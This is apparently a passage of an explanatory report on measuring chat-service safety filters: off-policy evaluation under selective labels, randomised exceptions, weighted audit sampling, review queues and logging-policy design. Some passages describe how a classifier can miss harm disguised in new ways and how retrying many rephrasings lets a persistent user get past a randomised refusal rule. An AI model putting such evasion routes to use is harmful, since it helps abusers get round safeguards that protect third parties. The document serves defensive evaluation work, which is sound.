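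Adaptation can also make a looser rule look worse in advance than it would be. If legitimate users have given up after repeated refusals, the old log contains too few of their requests, so the share of dangerous requests in the band is too high. If 2,000 legitimate requests returned without any additional misuse, the gain would rise from 1,500 units to 3,500. Under a tighter rule, some abusers may stop, as many did after deletions on Facebook, while the most determined change how they ask or move elsewhere. The misuse rate at a given score may then change even though the classifier has not.

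Retraining a filter on its own logs can make these errors worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the right model as any available model could be, even if nobody changes their behaviour. In its example, every applicant would repay a loan, but 90% belong to a type that the current model rejects. A model trained on all applicants would treat both types alike, but one trained only on the accepted 10% favours their type as strongly as it can, because its data include no repayments from the other type.

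The researchers also simulated a lender whose decisions changed applicants' credit scores over 400 rounds of retraining. Adding data from earlier rounds barely helped, and a doubly robust estimator became unstable, possibly because the fixed threshold violated its assumptions. A method that used worst-case bounds for rejected applicants came closest to matching a model trained on everyone's outcomes.

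Those bounds combine two limits, the Lipschitz constant and a cap on how much the outcome for the same kind of case can change when the model changes. A moderation team that expects users to adapt needs both, and has to widen its bounds as the new rule moves farther from the old one. It cannot estimate the cap from old logs of a single fixed rule, because they contain no response to a change. In the main simulation, repayment rates at a given credit score did not depend on the model, and the lender already knew the Lipschitz constant. In a further test, the lender estimated the constant from a small number of applicants accepted at random.

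## Randomised exceptions and audit samples

By accepting a few applicants at random, the simulated lender got evidence that its fixed rule could never have produced. A chat service can also deliberately collect the data it lacks, using randomised exceptions or audit samples. A randomised exception changes what happens to a user, for example when the service answers 5% of the requests it would normally refuse. For an audit sample, the service treats everyone as usual, but reviewers read a random selection of the exchanges that the monitoring policy did not flag.

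Answering some of the 6,000 requests that score between 0.8 and 0.9 gives an estimate of m, the share that would lead to misuse. Refusing a random few below 0.8 shows how many legitimate users rephrase, give up or leave, which managers need to know before they tighten the rule. An audit shows how much harm the monitoring policy misses, but it can't be used to estimate m, because a reviewer who reads a refused request doesn't know what the user would have done with an answer.

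Payment companies also have selective labels, because a cardholder cannot dispute a transaction that the company has blocked. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* proposes adding a small amount of randomness to the live system for Stripe's fraud models.

Social platforms can limit the harm by making exceptions temporary. Meta exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement, as a baseline for measuring what enforcement achieves. It calls this subset *integrity holdouts* and still acts on the content within 28 days. A chat service has no equivalent, because it can't take back an answer that someone has already read.

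### What a random audit can detect

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 unflagged exchanges is harmful, and reviewers read 100,000 of them chosen at random. They will find about 10 harmful ones. If they find 10 and the cases are independent, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000. At a minute per exchange, the review takes nearly 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work.

The precision depends on the number of harmful exchanges found. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 cases, or almost a million reviews. If a new filter halved the rate, audits of 100,000 exchanges before and after would find about 10 and 5 cases, a difference of 5 with a standard error of about 4. An audit of that size that found no cases would still be useful, because it would put the rate below about 0.3 per 10,000 with 95% confidence.

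Language models make large audit samples affordable to label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses them to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area. This is typically enough to detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. In many areas, however, ambiguous labelling decisions and shifts in topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does, and additional labels don't reduce that part of the variation.

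### Sampling more heavily at high scores

Reviewers find more harm per hour if they concentrate on exchanges that a classifier scores as risky. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every exchange has some chance of selection and the analyst weights each reviewed exchange by one over that chance, as in IPS.

In this example, 100 of a million unflagged exchanges are harmful, and reviewers can review 100,000 exchanges. The 100,000 highest-scoring exchanges contain 95 of the harmful ones. The table compares three ways to allocate the reviews and gives standard errors for the estimated number of harmful exchanges, whose true value is 100.

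| Share reviewed (high-scoring / others) | Harmful found | Standard error | Harmful found if all 100 score low | Standard error in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 59% / 4.5% | 56 | 13 | 4.5 | 46 |
| 90% / 1.1% | 86 | 21 | 1.1 | 94 |

The middle design reviews each group at a rate proportional to the square root of its harm rate, which gives the smallest standard error for this budget. The last design finds more harmful exchanges but measures the total less accurately, because each one it finds among the low scores counts as 90.

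The last two columns cover harms that the classifier fails to recognise, such as harmful requests disguised in a new way. The heaviest sampling then has a 33% chance of finding no cases, compared with 1% for the middle design and almost zero for a uniform sample. An audit that finds no cases also gives an estimated standard error of zero, so the result looks precise when it is badly wrong. A team that wants to discover unfamiliar harms should reserve a good part of its budget for a uniform sample.

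Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight of

w = C · (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views, s is its risk score, γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small positive number that keeps every item eligible. Setting γ to 1 raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1.

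Dobi and colleagues also simulated a classifier that became worse at separating violations from other content. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals widened by up to 63%. The effective sample size barely changed despite the wider intervals, so they also monitor the number of violations in the sample.

An audit can have its own no-overlap region if it doesn't give every item a minimum chance of selection. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, used classifiers to flag Reddit comments and had people label a sample of the flagged comments. They estimated that 4.28% of comments in 97 popular communities broke widely shared rules in 2020–21 (95% interval 2.50% to 6.26%), and that moderators removed only about one in ten of these. The classifiers caught 99% of violations in testing, but they were trained on comments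 that moderators had removed. If moderators consistently miss some kind of violation, the classifiers may miss it too, and the true rate would be higher.

Some organisations use the same reviews for both enforcement and measurement. The US tax authority, the IRS, instead audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and runs separate audits of suspicious returns to collect it. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to serve both purposes with the same audits, using data from 2006 to 2014. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in plenty of revenue but gave a substantially biased estimate of total unpaid tax. The paper's alternative groups returns by predicted risk, favours the riskier groups and picks at random within each group. It collected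 comparable revenue and gave unbiased estimates, although they varied more.

### Review queues that learn from their own labels

Most human review aims to remove harm rather than measure it. Meta combines many risk models, each trained or written to catch a particular kind of violation, and learns how reliable a model is only when reviewers check the posts it flags. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a system must choose between options while learning how good they are.

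The system estimates how each risk model's scores relate to the severity of the violations that reviewers find, and updates these estimates every five minutes. It then adds a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for a new risk model with few labels. Reviewers therefore see enough of the posts the new model flags to find out whether it works.

Meta compared the bandit with its previous system in August 2021, over about 2.1 million reviews. With the same number of reviewers, the bandit increased "integrity value" by 13% (95% interval 0.9% to 25.2%). This metric multiplies the severity of a violation by its predicted future views plus a constant. The improvement is probably real, but the interval is too wide to tell how large it was.

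The exploration improves the queue but doesn't make the log much easier to use for off-policy evaluation. Given the same labels and posts, the system always ranks the same post first, so the others have a propensity of zero at that moment. Avadhanula and colleagues also simulated Thompson sampling, which chooses partly at random, but it did worse.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue that this kind of bandit also explores too little. It sends a post to reviewers if a correct decision might be valuable, but doesn't account for how the label would improve later automated decisions. Their algorithm adds a separate queue for posts whose labels would improve the classifier most. This queue has priority but never holds more than one post, so it can't use up the reviewers' time.

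The algorithm also accounts for congestion. It sends a post to review only if the expected loss from leaving the decision to the classifier exceeds the delay the post would impose on others, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. A fixed review threshold sends too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when they are idle. Lykouris and Weng support these claims with proofs and simulations but not with a live test. Under such a system, a post's chance of review depends on the length of the queue, so the log has to record that length.

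### Designing a log for later evaluation

If a service is going to randomise, it can choose the probabilities that will make later estimates most accurate. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, look for the logging policy that minimises the mean squared error of the IPS estimate. If the team knows the target policy π and the expected outcome μ of each action, and the outcome is always 0 or 1, the best logging policy is

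π₀(a | x) = π(a | x) · √μ(a, x) / Σ_b π(b | x) · √μ(b, x),

where b runs over all the possible actions.

For example, suppose a streaming service wants to evaluate a policy that recommends song A 10% of the time and song B 90% of the time. When a song is recommended, users play it 90% of the time if it is A and 10% of the time if it is B. The best logging policy recommends A 25% of the time. Under the target policy, plays of A would come from few recommendations, so recommending A more often gives a more precise estimate than running the target policy itself. It also leads to more plays while the service collects the data.

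In moderation, that side benefit becomes a danger, because the outcome is a harm and the criterion includes the estimate's error but not the harm done in obtaining it. Misuse after a refusal is zero, so the formula gives refusals no probability in the band, and the service would answer all 6,000 requests. That would estimate m very accurately but cause about 900 cases of misuse a month.

A moderation team can instead minimise the error for a fixed amount of expected misuse. Let M_s be the number of requests at score s that would lead to misuse, and p_s the share the service answers. The variance of the IPS total is Σ M_s · (1 − p_s)/p_s, and the expected misuse during the experiment is Σ M_s · p_s. For a given amount of expected misuse, the variance is smallest when p_s is the same at every score.

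The earlier design, which answered 5% of the lower half of the band and 0.5% of the upper half, would lead to about 25 cases of misuse, with a standard error of 313. Answering 2.75% of the whole band would lead to as many cases but reduce the standard error to 178. The uneven design makes sense only if misuse is more serious at higher scores.

Douglas and colleagues also cover situations where the team knows less:

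- If the team knows neither the target policy nor the outcomes, choosing every action equally often minimises the worst possible error.
- If it plans to evaluate several target policies, it should replace π(a | x) with the square root of the average of their squared probabilities. For cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.9, with equal weight and a limit on misuse, this means answering 71% as large a share above 0.85 as below it.
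- If it has only rough predictions of the outcomes, it should move them towards their average, and move them further the noisier they are.
- If it can't implement the best policy, a simple one that favours actions with high predicted outcomes can come close. In one simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from such a policy were as informative as 100,000 from a uniform one.

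With little data, a logging policy that never takes some actions can give a lower mean squared error, since a biased estimate may have a smaller error than a very noisy one. Douglas and colleagues derive a probability above which including an action always lowers the error. In the refusal example, this threshold is about 0.11%, or seven answers a month. An experiment that small would give a better estimate than IPS with no answers, but the estimate would be far too imprecise to decide whether to change the rule.

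### Objections to randomising a safeguard

In the 5% experiment, the service knowingly answers 300 requests that its own filter flags as dangerous, and 45 of them lead to misuse. The victims didn't agree to take part and may never use the service. Random refusals are unfair in a different way, because they deny help to people the service has no reason to suspect. Henderson and colleagues note that critics make the same complaint about random tax audits, which burden honest taxpayers.

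One reply is that the existing rule also harms people. If 15% of the 6,000 requests would lead to misuse, the rule turns away 5,100 legitimate requests a month. With the earlier values of 1 unit of benefit for a legitimate answer and 4 units of harm for a case of misuse, the experiment has a small net benefit of 75 units, from 255 legitimate answers and 45 cases of misuse. This reply is only partly convincing, because the benefits go to users and the harm may fall on others. It is most convincing when the harm is minor or falls on the user who made the request.

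A service can also randomise only near the threshold, where the filter is least sure that refusing is right. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, study this for scholarships and customer rewards. They rank people by a score, treat those at the top, leave those at the bottom untreated and randomise a share Δ in the middle. If half of the people receive the treatment and outcomes follow a straight line for each group, the efficiency relative to a design with no randomisation is

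1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²).

Randomising everyone is therefore equivalent to having four times as much data, randomising half is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much, and randomising a tenth is equivalent to having only 6% more. But the straight-line model may be wrong, and even a narrow randomised band gives direct evidence about the cases inside it.

A refusal rule usually affects far fewer than half of all requests. For such unbalanced cases, *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) proves that two treatment probabilities can be enough, one below a certain score and a higher one above it. For refusals, such a design could require exceptions even at the highest scores. Limiting exceptions to a band near the threshold makes estimates somewhat less accurate, but it is usually the right choice for a safety filter.

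Randomising milder actions reduces the harm further. Above the threshold, the service could give general safety advice, pass the request to a less capable model or ask a reviewer to approve the answer first. Below the threshold, it could show a warning instead of refusing. The results then apply to the milder action, so the managers still have to make assumptions about full answers.

Staff who dislike the experiment may be tempted to override individual draws. Owen and Varian recall a study of school milk in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in which some schools gave the milk to the children who seemed to need it most. That may have been the best use of the milk, but it badly damaged the evidence of its effects. A moderation team should agree on which cases to exclude before the draw, so that nobody has to choose between following the design and preventing an obvious harm.

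### Harms too severe to randomise

Some requests, such as those for help with weapons that could kill many people, should be excluded from the experiment entirely, because no estimate would justify answering even one. Including them would also reveal very little. If 1 in 10,000 answers led to a catastrophe, 300 answers would have a 97% chance of producing none, and the managers could then conclude only that the rate was probably below 1%. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers without a catastrophe, or more than eight years at 300 a month.

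The bounds for missing outcomes are therefore still needed for excluded requests. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 requests in the band fall into an excluded category, and the service answers 5% of the other 5,000. If 15% of those answers lead to misuse, the estimate for the 5,000 is 750 cases, with a 95% interval of about 520 to 980. The excluded requests could add from 0 to 1,000 more cases, and the harm per case could be far greater than 4 units.

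The managers can apply different rules within the band. Answering the 5,000 is worthwhile if fewer than 1,000 lead to misuse, so the experiment supports loosening the rule for them while keeping it for the excluded category. This depends on a classifier that reliably recognises the severe requests. Auditing the requests it places in the milder category before any exceptions begin would help to test that.

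### Accounts, threads and repeated attempts

A separate random draw for each request makes it easy for persistent attackers to get an answer by retrying. If the service answers 5% of requests in the band, someone who sends 20 versions of a request has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Such an experiment also can't show what would happen if the service answered every request, because the same person can receive both answers and refusals.

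Randomising by account avoids both problems. The service places 5% of accounts in an exception group and applies the looser rule to all their eligible requests, so an attacker with one account has only a 5% chance of benefiting. The evaluator can then compare the two groups' later behaviour, including whether they return or trigger more serious flags. People with several accounts can still compare results across them, so the service should give linked accounts the same assignment where it can.

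The estimates become less precise because one draw now decides many requests. If the 900 cases of misuse came from 300 accounts with three cases each, the standard error would rise from 131 to 226. The evaluator has to calculate it from account totals, because treating the requests as independent would understate it. A limit on exceptions per account would reduce the harm and the influence of the busiest users, but the experiment would then measure a rule with the same limit.

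On social platforms, one person's treatment can also affect other people. On Facebook, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking by others in short threads, so an experiment on deletion should assign whole threads to one rule. Douglas and colleagues warn that their assumptions can fail on platforms with network effects. If a looser rule's reputation attracts new users, randomising by account is not enough. The service would have to randomise whole regions or products, and few companies have enough of these for a precise estimate.
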